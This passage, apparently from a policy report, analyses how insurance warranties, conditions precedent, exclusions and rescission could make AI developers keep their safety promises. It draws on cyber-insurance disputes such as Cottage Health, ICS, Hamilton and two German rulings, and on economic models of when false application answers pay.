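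### How insurers write the strictness back in

UK insurers cannot contract out of section 9. They can contract out of sections 10 and 11 if they state the term's effect clearly and take sufficient steps to draw the term to the customer's attention before the contract begins. A large AI developer with its own lawyers and insurance broker would find it hard to argue that it had missed such a term.

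Insurers can also use standard wording. Lonham's policy incorporated a model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers in the London market. Part of the model clause makes it a condition precedent that certain "critical information" is accurate when the policy begins, and leaves a blank where an insurer could list a developer's most important safety controls. Section 9 might prevent the insurer from enforcing that condition, for the same reason it might prevent the insurer from enforcing a warranty about the present.

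In *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent*, the law firm Pinsent Masons explains that calling a term a condition precedent is important but not decisive, and that giving every term this label will not work if it doesn't suit some of them. If a court decides that a term is only an ordinary condition, the insurer can claim damages for the breach but cannot decline the claim. Those damages are usually of little use, because the breach rarely costs the insurer much. If the term is a true condition precedent, the insurer can decline the claim, but the policy survives and the insurer may still have to pay later claims.

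In New York, an insurer used an exclusion, a term that removes certain losses from cover, to avoid the materiality test. Carlton Fields' *New York Federal Court Enforces Exclusion Barring Coverage for Claims* describes the case, *Mt. Hawley v. Beach Cruiser*. Two people who had rented a house in Charleston, South Carolina, for a long weekend fell from a second-floor balcony when its railing collapsed. They sued the owner and the property manager, who sought cover from their liability insurer, Mt. Hawley.

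The insurance application had asked whether the applicants rented any of their properties by the day or week, and they had answered "No". Mt. Hawley found that three of their 30 properties were on the short-term rental sites Vrbo and Airbnb. The policy stated that it would not cover "any claim" if the application contained incorrect or incomplete information. The applicants argued that their answer was reasonably accurate, since it was right for most of the properties. The judge called the answer "100% false" and ruled for Mt. Hawley without considering whether it was material.

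New York's section 3105 normally requires a misrepresentation to be material, but the judge held that it limits only an insurer's power to rescind a policy, not the exclusions that define what the policy covers. This reasoning is open to doubt, and other courts may disagree with it. Section 3105 provides that an immaterial misrepresentation may neither void a policy nor "defeat recovery thereunder", yet Mt. Hawley's clause seems to let one defeat recovery. The judge was also influenced by the applicants' long experience of negotiating insurance, which most AI developers' risk managers would share.

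If the ruling stands, it gives insurers something close to the old "basis of the contract" clause. A developer that miscounted the employees with access to its servers could lose its cover for an injury unrelated to the error, even if the correct number would not have changed the premium. Cyber insurers have already tried such terms, as in the policy of the hospital group Cottage Health.

### Warranties in ordinary contracts

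In other commercial contracts, a warranty is a promise that a fact is true, and a breach normally leads to damages but the contract continues. A warranty can still protect a party that would have no case for misrepresentation, including one that doubts what the other side says.

The leading New York example is *CBS v. Ziff-Davis Publ. Co* (1990), decided by the state's Court of Appeals. In November 1984, CBS agreed to buy 12 consumer magazines from Ziff-Davis for $362.5 million. Ziff-Davis warranted that its report of the magazines' income and expenses was fair and followed standard accounting principles. The contract allowed CBS to investigate and provided that the warranties would remain in force whatever CBS found.

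After its accountants examined the books, CBS came to believe the figures were wrong. When it complained, Ziff-Davis insisted the figures were right and threatened legal action if CBS did not go through with the purchase. The two companies completed the sale on 4 February 1985, after agreeing that neither was giving up any rights. CBS then sued, alleging that it had paid too much. The lower courts dismissed its warranty claim because it had not believed the figures and therefore had not relied on them.

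New York's highest court revived the claim. It held that CBS did not have to believe the figures when it completed the purchase, as long as it had bargained for Ziff-Davis's promise that they were true. It quoted Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1946 that a warranty is meant to "relieve the promisee of any duty to ascertain the fact for himself". The party giving the warranty in effect agrees to cover the other side's loss if the statement is untrue.

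Judge Bellacosa dissented, noting that CBS had the right to refuse to complete the purchase if the warranties were false, but had instead gone ahead despite its doubts and then sued to recover part of the price. His objection has some force, since a buyer could use a known defect to get a discount it never negotiated. The majority answered that Ziff-Davis had pressed CBS to complete the purchase despite those doubts, and should not then be able to use them to defeat the claim. The court decided only that CBS could sue, not whether the figures were wrong.

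Federal courts have since read the decision more narrowly. In *Galli v. Metz* (1992), a federal appeals court reasoned that a buyer may lose its claim if it learns from the seller itself that a warranted fact is untrue, unless the buyer expressly preserves its rights. Kwestel's *Express Warranty as Contractual* examines how courts should decide such cases if they treat a warranty like any other contract term.

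A bank that doubts an AI developer's account of its security could therefore ask for a warranty instead of paying for an investigation. If the bank suspects before signing that the account is false, it should state in the contract that it keeps its rights regardless. An insurer that wants to rescind a policy is in a weaker position, because it may lose the right to rescind if it already knew the truth. But the bank would still have to prove that the developer broke the warranty and how much it lost as a result.

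### One promise written five ways

Suppose a developer tells its insurer or its customer that two people must approve every export of model weights, meaning any transfer out of its secure servers. The developer's liability policy runs for a calendar year. In June, a software fault disables the second approval for a week, and one engineer copies the weights to a new data centre without a colleague's approval. If nobody had exported weights that week, the developer would not have broken a promise about "every export". That same week, the developer's chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, and the developer has to compensate the user.

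The missing approval had nothing to do with the user's injury. The table shows what would probably happen under each version of the promise, assuming the control was working when the developer applied for cover.

| Form | Wording | Result in New York | Result in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | "Two people approve every export of model weights" (in the application) | The insurer pays, because the answer was true when the developer gave it | The same |
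| Insurance warranty | "The developer warrants that two people will approve every export during the policy period" | The insurer pays if the policy lists injury and theft of weights as distinct kinds of loss. Otherwise it may refuse if the lapse materially increased the risk of a covered loss | The insurer pays if the developer shows that the lapse could not have increased the risk of this injury |
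| Condition precedent | "The insurer is liable for a claim only if two people approved every export during the policy period" | The same as for a warranty, because section 3106 covers both | The same as for a warranty, because section 11 covers both |
| Exclusion | "This policy does not cover loss arising from an export that two people did not approve" | The insurer pays, because the injury did not arise from the export | The same |
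| Commercial warranty | "The developer warrants to the customer that two people will approve every export during this contract" | The customer can sue for the breach, but recovers little or nothing if the lapse cost it nothing | The same |

Under the rule in *De Hahn*, the insurance warranty would have left the developer without cover for the injury or for anything else that happened in the rest of the year. Modern law is much less strict about an unrelated loss, although in New York the result may depend on how the policy divides the losses it covers.

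The outcome would be different if a thief stole the weights from the new data centre because of the unapproved export. The exclusion would apply, and the insurer could probably also refuse the claim under the warranty or the condition precedent. In the UK, this would be true even if the thief caused the damage months after the developer fixed the fault, because section 10 also removes cover for later losses caused by something that happened during the breach. A customer with a commercial warranty could claim its losses from the theft.

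An insurer that had only a representation would still have to pay for the theft. The developer told the truth in its application, so the insurer would have no grounds to rescind the policy, and the developer would not have to answer about the control again until it renewed.

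## What happened when cyber insurers challenged false security answers?

Cyber insurers have avoided paying for several attacks by arguing that the insured organisation's security fell short of what it had promised or what its policy required. Courts have rarely decided whether the insurers were right. In the United States, a dispute with the hospital group Cottage Health stalled over which court should hear it, and the manufacturer International Control Services agreed to rescind its policy within two months of being sued by its insurer. The Canadian city of Hamilton accepted its insurer's refusal to pay and did not sue. German courts have decided at least two contested cases, one for the insurer and one for the policyholder.

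### Cottage Health

Columbia Casualty, a subsidiary of the insurer CNA, sold Cottage Health a cyber policy for the year beginning 1 October 2013. It covered up to $10 million for claims over patients' privacy and up to $5 million for responding to a breach. Patients later alleged that anyone could reach about 32,500 confidential medical records over the internet between 8 October and 2 December 2013. According to Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), Cottage's file-transfer settings allowed anonymous access, so people could find the records through Google.

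Cottage had completed a "Risk Control Self Assessment" as part of its application. It answered "yes" to every question in the table.

| Columbia's question | What Columbia said it found after the breach |
|---|---|
| Do you check for security patches at least weekly and install them within 30 days? | Software so old that patches for it no longer existed |
| Do you replace factory default settings so that your systems are secure? | Default settings that had allowed anonymous access ever since the server's operating system was new, and default or missing passwords across the network |
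| Do you reassess your exposure to security threats at least yearly? | No regular risk assessments, and security policies that Cottage reviewed once every three years |
| Do you have a way to detect unauthorised access to sensitive information? | No vulnerability scanner |
| Do you audit outside firms that hold sensitive information every year, and require them to have enough money or insurance to cover a breach? | A vendor, INSYNC, that could not contribute to the patients' settlement, and no evidence of audits when Columbia asked for it |

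These are one side's allegations, and some are stronger than others. If Cottage's software was too old to receive patches, Cottage can't have been installing them within 30 days. But a vulnerability scanner looks for weaknesses in a network, so not having one doesn't prove Cottage had no way to detect intruders.

The patients sued in January 2014 and settled for $4.125 million. Columbia paid the settlement, along with more than $168,000 in legal costs and more than $860,000 for responding to the breach. It reserved the right to reclaim the total, more than $5.1 million, from Cottage.

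The policy gave Columbia several grounds for doing so, because it used the same answers in different types of term:

- **Representation.** Cottage declared that its answers were true and were "the basis of this Policy", a formula that UK insurers can no longer use to turn answers into warranties. The policy deemed the answers material. It was void if the application contained a misrepresentation that Cottage made with intent to deceive or that materially affected the risk.
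- **Warranty and condition precedent.** One clause did both jobs. In it, Cottage "warrants, as a condition precedent to coverage", that it will maintain all the risk controls identified in its application.
- **Exclusion.** The policy did not cover any loss "in any way involving" a failure to "continuously implement" those controls. This extended to controls that Cottage had described in related information, even orally.

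The overlap could have mattered a great deal, because there are two accounts of how the breach happened. Columbia alleged that the controls had never existed. California Healthline's *Liability Insurer Moves To Recoup $4.13M in Claims Paid* reports that an outside vendor removed protections on the records without telling the hospitals. If the vendor did so after Cottage applied, the answer Cottage gave about its settings may have been true at the time, and Columbia would have had a weaker case for rescission on that point. Columbia could still have relied on the warranty or the exclusion, since both required Cottage to keep its controls in place. The exclusion made an exception for an "Insured Person" who got around a control negligently or without permission, so Cottage might have had a defence if that term covered the vendor's staff.

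John Buchanan, a lawyer at Covington, suggests in *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage* that Cottage might have avoided the dispute by getting the exclusion changed or removed. He adds that the parties could have limited rescission to intentional misrepresentations of material facts. Under California's ordinary rule, an honest mistake can be grounds for rescission.

Columbia first sued in May 2015, asking the court to declare that it owed nothing and to order Cottage to repay it. But the policy required the two sides to try mediation or another form of dispute resolution before suing, and to wait at least 60 days after any mediation ended. Columbia had not done this, and a federal judge dismissed the case in July 2015 rather than pausing it as Columbia had asked, according to Larose and Adams, in *Federal Court Dismisses (Without Prejudice) CNA's Cyber Insurance Lawsuit*. Columbia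 remained free to sue again. Business Insurance (2015) called the dismissal a victory for policyholders but noted that the judge had not ruled on whether the exclusion was acceptable.

Mediation failed in February 2016. Columbia sued again on 31 May, this time also asking for rescission. Cottage sued in a California state court, which held a hearing on preliminary issues that October (Trellis court records, 2016). The federal judge paused Columbia's case because of the state case, and Columbia appealed (Sistrunk, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*, 2017). Cottage replied that the order could not be appealed (Sistrunk, *Cyberattack Coverage Case Rightly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*).

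The appeal was still undecided in September 2017, according to Mealey's *Insurer court erred in abdicating its duty to exercise and retain jurisdiction* (2017), and the two sides were still arguing about procedure more than two years after Columbia first sued. There appears to be no public report of how the appeal or either lawsuit ended.

California's Attorney General got a result sooner, in November 2017, when Cottage agreed to pay the state a $2 million penalty and improve its data security, Advisen reports. Cottage had suffered a second breach in 2015, which exposed the records of 4,596 patients. The state's case relied on medical privacy and unfair competition laws, so it did not depend on what Cottage had told its insurer.

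### International Control Services

In March 2022, International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. Taft reports that Travelers asked whether ICS "requires multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access", and ICS answered "yes". Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity to log in, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. It matters most for administrative accounts because they can change or switch off other parts of the system.

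The chief executive and a person responsible for network security signed the application, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). The policy began on 4 April. In May, ICS suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand money to release it. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall", the barrier between its network and the internet. It said that ICS did not use MFA to protect the server or any other digital assets.

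On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, saying it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth. ICS had a possible defence, because the question did not say "all" privileged access, and ICS did require MFA for some of it, namely managing the firewall. Taft thought Travelers might struggle to persuade a court to accept its reading of the answer.

But ICS had also suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020, when hackers got in with an administrator's username and password. MFA is meant to stop this kind of attack, so ICS had good reason to understand what the question was about. ICS told Travelers about the earlier attack when it applied, and said it had since improved its security. That gave Travelers an obvious reason to ask what the improvements were, although the reports don't mention whether it did.

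The court never had to decide between the two readings. On 26 August, 51 days after Travelers sued, the parties jointly asked it to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception". According to Insurance Journal, they agreed that the policy would cover nobody for past, present or future claims, and that each side would pay its own legal costs.

ICS did not publicly explain why it agreed to rescission. It may have concluded that its answer was false, or been unwilling to pay for a long lawsuit while recovering from an attack. The agreement shows that an insurer can obtain rescission quickly when the insured doesn't contest it, but it is weak evidence that Travelers would have won if ICS had.

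### Hamilton

Hamilton's insurer refused to pay under an exclusion for missing multi-factor authentication (MFA), so it did not have to show that the city had given a false answer, and the reported dispute was not about one. The policy did not cover "any losses where the absence of MFA was the root cause" of a breach, according to a staff report that CBC quoted in *Insurance won't cover $5M in City of Hamilton claims for cyberattack*.

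A 2021 audit warned the city of serious weaknesses in its security, but the audit's recommendations were still "largely unimplemented" when the attack came, according to Hamilton Independent's *Recommendations from 2021 remained largely unimplemented*. City staff knew about the policy's MFA requirement by autumn 2022 and piloted MFA in a few departments in 2023. Staff told councillors that a wider rollout began in January 2024, according to CHCH's *Councillors seek answers after Hamilton denied insurance claim for 2024 cyberattack*.

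On 25 February 2024, attackers disabled roughly 80 per cent of the city's network and demanded about C$18.5 million, which the city did not pay. Councillor Brad Clark complained that the city had "full knowledge we were not compliant with the exclusion in 2023" but that staff had not told the council (Global News, *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim*, 2025).

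The insurer refused claims worth about C$5 million, much less than the attack cost the City of Hamilton. According to the city, response and recovery cost about C$18.3 million through June 2025. More than C$14 million of that went to outside experts, CP24 reports. If the insurer had paid the refused claims in full, the city would still have had to pay about C$13.3 million itself.

Cyrus Tehrani, the city's acting chief information officer, disputed the insurer's view of the cause, telling reporters that the breach would have happened even with MFA in place. The city said the attackers had got in through an internet-facing server. Tehrani had an interest in saying the breach would have happened anyway, since his department was responsible for the unfinished MFA rollout, but an exclusion like this depends on whether MFA would have prevented the breach.

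Lawyers hired by the city to review the refusal confirmed that the city had failed to follow the policy's terms. The city decided not to sue, and later renewed its cyber insurance after strengthening its controls (Hamilton Independent, *Hamilton cyberattack insurance claim denied due to policy exclusion*). Without a lawsuit, no judge considered whether missing MFA was the root cause.

An AI developer's insurer could write a similar exclusion, for example for losses whose root cause was the absence of misuse monitoring. The insurer would not need to prove that the developer had lied, but it would need to prove that monitoring would probably have prevented the harm. The exclusion would also apply to a developer that had admitted its monitoring was incomplete, so it would penalise the missing control rather than a false statement about it.

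### Two German rulings on the same question

In two cases decided by German courts, the insurer had asked the applicant to confirm that all its stationary and mobile work computers had up-to-date software against malware, and that it installed available security updates promptly. Both applicants wrongly answered "yes", but only one lost its cover.

In May 2023, the Regional Court of Tübingen issued what Clyde & Co's *First cyber insurance case law in Germany* (2023) describes as the country's first court decision on cyber insurance. In 2020, an employee of the insured company had opened an email attachment that looked like an invoice but contained ransomware. The ransomware spread from the employee's laptop through the network and brought down many servers.

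According to a lecture by Höld, a German lawyer, the firm had wrongly answered "yes" to seven of the insurer's eight questions. Some servers had gone without available security updates for years. The insurer tried to rescind the policy. It also argued that the firm had increased the risk and caused the loss through gross negligence, for instance by not using two-factor authentication.

The court rejected all these arguments. It found the firm had proved that any wrong answers neither caused the attack nor affected how much the insurer owed, so the firm kept its cover. Arkansas similarly requires a connection between the misrepresentation and the loss, but here the insured had the burden of proof. The court also reasoned that the servers were in the same condition when the insurer agreed to cover them, and the insurer could have asked more about them then, so it could not later treat their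 condition as gross negligence. Clyde & Co considered that last point far from settled.

The second case concerned a timber wholesaler with more than 400 employees and an online shop. Its head of IT had answered the insurer's questions without checking the systems or asking anyone. After an attack, investigators found that the shop ran on a server too old to receive security updates and that anti-virus software was missing. The machine that controlled access for more than 70 users still had its factory settings.

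The Regional Court of Kiel ruled for the insurer in May 2024, and the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein upheld the decision in January 2025, as Krahn (2025) explains in *Cyber-Versicherung*. The courts rejected the wholesaler's argument that "work computers" meant the machines on employees' desks, which had virus scanners, and not its servers. Lecture slides from the university TH Köln quote the Kiel court's reasoning that a firm insuring its whole network would readily see that the insurer's assessment depended on the firm's protection against outside attacks.

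The appeal court also found that the wholesaler had deceived its insurer, even though the head of IT may have believed that everything was in order. The court said he must have realised that the insurer did not want guessed answers to such specific questions. It treated answering at random, without adequate knowledge, as a deliberate falsehood.

This finding probably explains why the two cases ended differently. In the Tübingen case, according to Promok (2026) in *Die Cyberversicherung*, the insurer had not proved deceit, so the firm could defend itself by showing that its answers had not caused the loss. The wholesaler's insurer avoided the whole contract because of deceit.

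Under the Schleswig ruling's reasoning, an AI developer in Germany would be worse off if its finance chief signed an application without asking the engineers. In Illinois, a form that asked only for answers to the best of the signer's "knowledge and belief" might protect the same finance chief.

### How much the public record can show

The public record of these disputes contains many allegations, refusals and settlements but few contested judgments on whether an answer was false. In *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* (Lawton, 2022), Scott Godes, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg, said that taking a client to court was hardly unique but differed from similar cases in which the insurer simply denied the claim. He said that rising premiums and shrinking coverage limits had "emboldened" insurers to choose the "nuclear option" of rescission.

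A firm that accepts an insurer's refusal to pay has no reason to publicise it, so the known disputes are probably a small and unusual sample. Hamilton's dispute became public because the city's staff report to elected councillors, and even the councillors waited 17 months for a full account. The known cases therefore can't show how often insurers check security answers after an attack, or how often those answers turn out to be false.

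American courts can be willing to rescind policies, despite the lack of judgments in cyber cases. In the 2025 *Call One* decision, which concerned professional liability insurance, the insurer won a contested case without a trial. Cyber cases may settle because the sums are modest compared with the cost of a lawsuit, or because neither side wants a judge to decide what a vague question meant. But after ICS and Cottage, it is still unclear how an American court would treat an answer true of only part of a firm's systems.

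In all these cases, the insurers alleged or relied on security failings only after an attack gave them a reason to investigate. Travelers had insured ICS for about a month when the attack happened. Without the attack, ICS might have held the policy for the full year, and Travelers might never have learned that MFA protected only the firewall.

### The argument over yes-or-no questions

Policyholders and their lawyers complain that insurers ask simple questions about complicated systems, then read the answers strictly once there is a claim to pay. ICS is the clearest example, since "yes" was accurate for its firewall but not for its server. The form apparently offered only two answers, and neither described the company's position accurately.

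Many application forms ask whether MFA is in place for all applications and APIs (connections through which one program uses another), according to Bird & Bird's *What is the problem and what should you do*. The question is clear enough, but a large company may have hundreds of applications, including a few old ones that cannot support MFA. The insurer may refuse cover if the company answers "no", even if its security is good, but a "yes" could give the insurer a reason to refuse a later claim. Bird & Bird reports that insurers now commonly scrutinise these answers after an incident.

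The insurers' reply has to be inferred from their arguments in court. Travelers read ICS's "yes" as a statement that MFA protected the company's servers. Columbia alleged that Cottage's breach came from the "complete absence" of the controls Cottage had described, not from a disagreement over detail. Columbia's form also had Cottage declare that its answers were true "after inquiry", which implies that somebody had checked. On this view, an applicant who finds a question unclear should ask the insurer what it means.

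Krahn, who advises businesses, tells them much the same thing. He warns them never to answer a question according to the reading that suits them best, and to inspect their systems and record the inspection before replying. That is sensible for a firm that wants to keep its cover, but it does not settle who should bear the loss when a question is badly written. New York courts put it on the insurer by reading unclear questions in the applicant's favour, while the Schleswig court put it on the applicant, at least where the question's purpose was obvious.

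The insurers have the better argument when the question is precise. Cottage said it installed patches within 30 days, which cannot reasonably be read as true of software that no longer receives patches. The question ICS answered left room for doubt, which favors the policyholders, because Travelers could have removed that doubt by adding "on all servers" or asking for a list of the accounts that MFA protected.

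Insurers would need more time to read such lists, and even more to check them. Promok notes that cyber insurers have no standard way of assessing risks and that assessing them already takes a lot of time and money. But Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* argues that failing to validate answers is costly for both sides. Travelers had to pay for an investigation and a lawsuit, and ICS learned only after an attack that it would not have the insurance it had bought.

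## Does the threat of losing cover make applicants tell the truth?

The threat of losing cover gives applicants a good reason to tell the truth when claims are fairly common and a claim is likely to expose a false answer. That reason is much weaker when the risk is a rare catastrophe, because the firm will probably never make the claim that would lead its insurer to investigate. An AI developer insuring against one could therefore expect to gain from a false answer, even if the insurer would almost certainly discover it after a disaster.

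### When a false answer pays

Suppose a firm lacks a safety control that its insurer asks about, and is deciding whether to answer "yes" anyway. Four quantities matter:

- *s* is what the false answer saves. This is either the extra premium the firm would pay if it admitted the truth or the cost of installing the control, whichever is lower.
- *q* is the chance that the firm makes a claim during the policy.
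- *p* is the chance that a claim exposes the falsehood and the insurer voids the policy.
- *L* is the cover lost, meaning the payment the firm would have received, less the premium it gets back.

On average, the false answer pays when *s* is greater than *q* × *p* × *L*.

In the earlier example, the developer owed accident victims $60 million. Its false answer had saved it perhaps $1 million in premium, but rescission cost it $58 million. If it had weighed these sums in advance, it would have told the truth only if it thought the chance of both having such an accident and losing its cover was more than about 1.7 per cent.

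The table applies the formula to three hypothetical cases. The two cyber cases differ only in the chance of a claim. In the third, an AI developer insures against a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. Investigators would examine the developer closely after such an event, so *p* is high.

| Case | Saving (*s*) | Chance of a claim (*q*) | Chance of exposure (*p*) | Cover lost (*L*) | Expected loss (*q* × *p* × *L*) | Does the false answer pay? |
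|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber policy, claims rare | $200,000 | 2% | 50% | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Cyber policy, claims common | $200,000 | 10% | 50% | $10 million | $500,000 | No |
| AI catastrophe | $1 million | 0.1% | 90% | $100 million | $90,000 | Yes |

For the cyber policy, a false answer is no longer profitable once the chance of a claim rises above 4 per cent. If the chance is 2 per cent, better investigation would not help much. Even if the insurer discovered the lie whenever the firm made a claim, the firm would expect to lose $200,000, which is no more than it saved by lying.

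By lying, the AI developer saves 11 times what it expects to lose. The policy would need to be worth more than $1.1 billion to deter it. Repeating the lie at every renewal doesn't change the comparison, because the savings add up as fast as the risk does.

A large enough catastrophe could also bankrupt the developer with or without insurance. If it owed $10 billion and could not pay, a $100 million policy would not save it, so its shareholders would lose nothing more if the insurer voided the policy.

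### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares averages, but firms buy insurance because they don't want to bear a large loss, even an unlikely one. A firm that might not survive a $10 million loss could refuse to risk it for $200,000, even though lying pays on average.

A firm caught lying may also lose customers, struggle to find another insurer or face a fraud case. If these consequences would cost it a further $10 million, the expected loss in the 2 per cent cyber case doubles to $200,000, which cancels out the saving. An employee might also expose the lie even if there is no claim. But the executive who signs the form may have left the company before anything goes wrong, and so may care less about these consequences than its owners do.

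A missing control can make a claim more likely, so *q* should be the chance of a claim without the control. Suppose the chance of a claim is 2 per cent for a firm that uses MFA for its logins and 5 per cent for a firm that doesn't. The firm without MFA then expects to lose $250,000 by lying, so the lie no longer pays. The missing control may also raise *p*, since investigators who trace an attack to an account without MFA will also find the false answer. In the AI case, however, even a fivefold rise in the chance of a catastrophe would bring the expected loss to only $450,000, less than half the saving.

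The formula also assumes that the firm knows its answer is false. An applicant that is honestly mistaken isn't deciding whether to lie, but the threat of losing cover may affect how carefully it checks before answering. Suppose the finance chief in the 10 per cent cyber case thinks there is a one in five chance that a control isn't working. If a check finds a fault, the firm spends $200,000 on fixing it or on a higher premium, but avoids an expected loss of $500,000. A one in five chance of that $300,000 net gain is worth $60,000, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $60,000 for the check. In the 2 per cent case, the firm is financially better off not finding out.

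### Why an insurer might wait for a claim

Applicants know more about their own risk than insurers do, so economists have asked whether insurers should check answers before they sell a policy or only after a claim. In 1976, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz described how an insurer could get applicants to reveal their risk by offering two policies, an expensive one with full cover and a cheap one with partial cover. High-risk applicants prefer full cover because they are more likely to need it. Low-risk applicants choose the cheap policy, but must bear part of any loss themselves.

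Avinash Dixit proposed a better arrangement in 2000, based on the duty of good faith. The insurer asks applicants about their risk, accepts their answers and investigates only if they make a claim. If it finds that an applicant lied, it voids the policy. A high-risk applicant then has less to gain by posing as a low-risk one, so the insurer can offer low-risk applicants more cover at a low price. Lando (2016) explains in *Optimal Rules of Negligent Misrepresentation in Insurance Contract Law* that this makes some applicants better off than under Rothschild and Stiglitz's arrangement and none worse off.

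Waiting to investigate until a firm claims also saves a lot of money. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms and each investigation costs $50,000, checking all of them would cost $50 million. If 2 per cent of them claim in a year, checking only those 20 would cost $1 million. The other 980 might include many liars, but the insurer doesn't have to pay them anything that year.

Dixit assumed that applicants know their own risk. *On the Role of Good Faith in Insurance Contracting* (Dixit and Picard, 2002) relaxes that assumption. In its model, as Lando describes it, each applicant receives a signal about its risk that may be wrong, much as a finance chief might receive a wrong report from an engineer. The strict rule, which lets the insurer void the policy even over an honest mistake, is still best if the signal is wrong rarely enough.

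Dixit and Picard also asked who should prove whether a false answer was honest. If proof would cost both sides the same, they put the burden on the insurer, because applicants can't insure themselves against the cost of proving their innocence. They would move the burden to the applicant only if the applicant could produce the proof much more cheaply. An AI developer might well be in that position, since it holds the messages between its engineers and the person who signed the form.

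Lando argues that a more lenient rule can be better when checking is cheap. The insurer can check often and impose a small penalty, so honest applicants who make a mistake lose less. An insurer can cheaply scan a firm's public servers for old software, but inspecting an AI developer's internal controls is likely to be much harder, so his argument supports leniency less strongly for AI developers.

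The size of the penalty matters more when the insurer checks fewer claims, as an extension of Lando's example shows. He bases the example on a 1967 Canadian case in which a woman had denied having any mental disorder, although she had seen a psychiatrist as a teenager. She died in an unrelated car accident, and the court voided her life policy.

Lando supposes that such a policy pays 100, and that an applicant has a 6 per cent chance of dying if she has severe emotional problems and a 4 per cent chance if she doesn't. The fair premiums are therefore 6 and 4. An applicant who hides her problems pays 4, so she gains on average by lying if her policy is worth more than 4. The third column gives Lando's results for an insurer that checks every claim, and the fourth repeats the calculation for one that checks half.

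| Remedy | Payment if the insurer finds the lie | Average value of the policy if it checks every claim | Average value if it checks half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission, with the premium returned | 4 | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Payment reduced in proportion to the premium | 66.7 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Missing premium deducted from the payment | 98 | 5.88 | 5.94 |

Deducting the missing premium doesn't deter lying even if the insurer checks every claim. The proportionate remedy removes the gain from lying only if the insurer catches every lie. Rescission deters lying if the insurer catches more than about 35 per cent of lies. The UK's Insurance Act partly avoids this weakness by reserving the proportionate remedy for applicants who didn't mislead the insurer deliberately or recklessly, but an insurer that can't prove a lie was deliberate may be limited to that remedy.

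### Will the insurer actually check?

Dixit also assumed that an insurer could commit in advance to investigating a certain share of claims. In practice, an insurer usually decides whether to investigate after it receives a claim, when it has its own costs to consider. *Costly risk verification without commitment in competitive insurance markets* (Picard, 2009) studies a market in which insurers can pay to check a claimant's risk and void the policy, but can't commit to doing so.

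The threat of losing cover is unlikely to make every applicant tell the truth. If it did, the insurer would find no lies when it investigated claims and would save money by no longer investigating. Applicants who realised this could then lie safely. The likely result is that some applicants lie, often enough to make it worthwhile for the insurer to investigate some claims.

The larger the claim, the less suspicion an insurer needs to justify investigating it. If an investigation costs $100,000 and would uncover any lie, an insurer facing a $10 million claim should investigate if it thinks more than 1 in 100 such claimants have lied. For a $200,000 claim, it would need to think more than half have lied. The threat to investigate is therefore more believable for large policies, and an AI developer with a $100 million claim should expect close scrutiny.

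An insurer could also inspect some developers at random before anything went wrong, which would help with risks that almost never lead to claims. But rescission is a weak penalty at that stage, because the developer would get its premium back and lose cover for a loss it hadn't suffered. The policy would need another penalty for a false answer, such as a fixed payment.

An insurer that might avoid a large payment has a reason to investigate, but also a reason to look for any excuse not to pay. *Nitpicky Insurers and the Law of Contracts* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2017) examines how the law should deal with this. Its model concerns how careful policyholders are after they buy insurance, not what they say beforehand, but the insurer faces a similar choice between paying the claim and searching for evidence of misconduct that would hold up in court.

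In their view, letting insurers contest claims encourages policyholders to take care, as long as courts reject challenges the evidence doesn't support. If all the facts were freely available, the best policy would pay the full loss when the circumstances suggested that the policyholder had been careful, and nothing when they strongly suggested the opposite. In less clear cases it would pay part of the loss, an option that American rescission law mostly lacks.

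### What cyber questionnaires show

Truthful answers should help an insurer tell which applicants are more likely to claim. The insurance broker Marsh has data on this from its Cyber Self-Assessment, in which organisations report on their own security. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* lists 12 key controls, including MFA, tested backups and endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack.

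Since 2023, Marsh has compared organisations' answers about these controls with their insurance claims. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13 per cent less likely to suffer a serious cyber event. For every extra 25 per cent of workstations and laptops covered by EDR, a breach is 10 per cent less likely. Organisations whose MFA resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their login details, are 9 per cent less likely to be breached than those with ordinary MFA.

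These results suggest that a plain "yes" leaves out how widely a firm uses a control. One firm might have EDR on a quarter of its laptops and another on all of them, and both could say they have it. On Marsh's figures, the second firm would be roughly 27 to 30 per cent less likely to be breached. Marsh concluded that "simply deploying key cybersecurity controls is no longer enough" and that organisations must also manage them properly and use them throughout their systems.

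MFA is not among the five controls that Marsh found most effective, possibly because most organisations now report having it. Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* reports that, according to the 2025 study, businesses already understand the need for controls and should focus on deploying them.

If 95 out of 100 applicants answer "yes" to a question about MFA, an insurer learns little from a "yes", even if all of them are telling the truth. If ten of the 95 are lying, the answer doesn't show which ones. An insurer may refuse to cover a firm that answers "no", so a firm can gain much more from lying than a slightly lower premium.

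Marsh's results are correlations between claims and what organisations said about themselves. A firm that rehearses its response to a breach probably takes other precautions too, so the rehearsals may not account for the whole 13 per cent. False answers could also distort the results. If some firms without EDR say they have it, EDR will look less useful than it is.

Still, the answers must contain some truth, because random answers would not be related to claims in this way. That doesn't show that the threat of rescission keeps organisations honest, since they may answer truthfully because they want useful advice from their broker. To find out how many answers are false, researchers would need to compare the forms with scans of the firms' systems or with what investigators found after attacks. An outside scan would reveal an old public server, but it might not show whether administrators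 need MFA to log in, which was the issue in Travelers' dispute with ICS.

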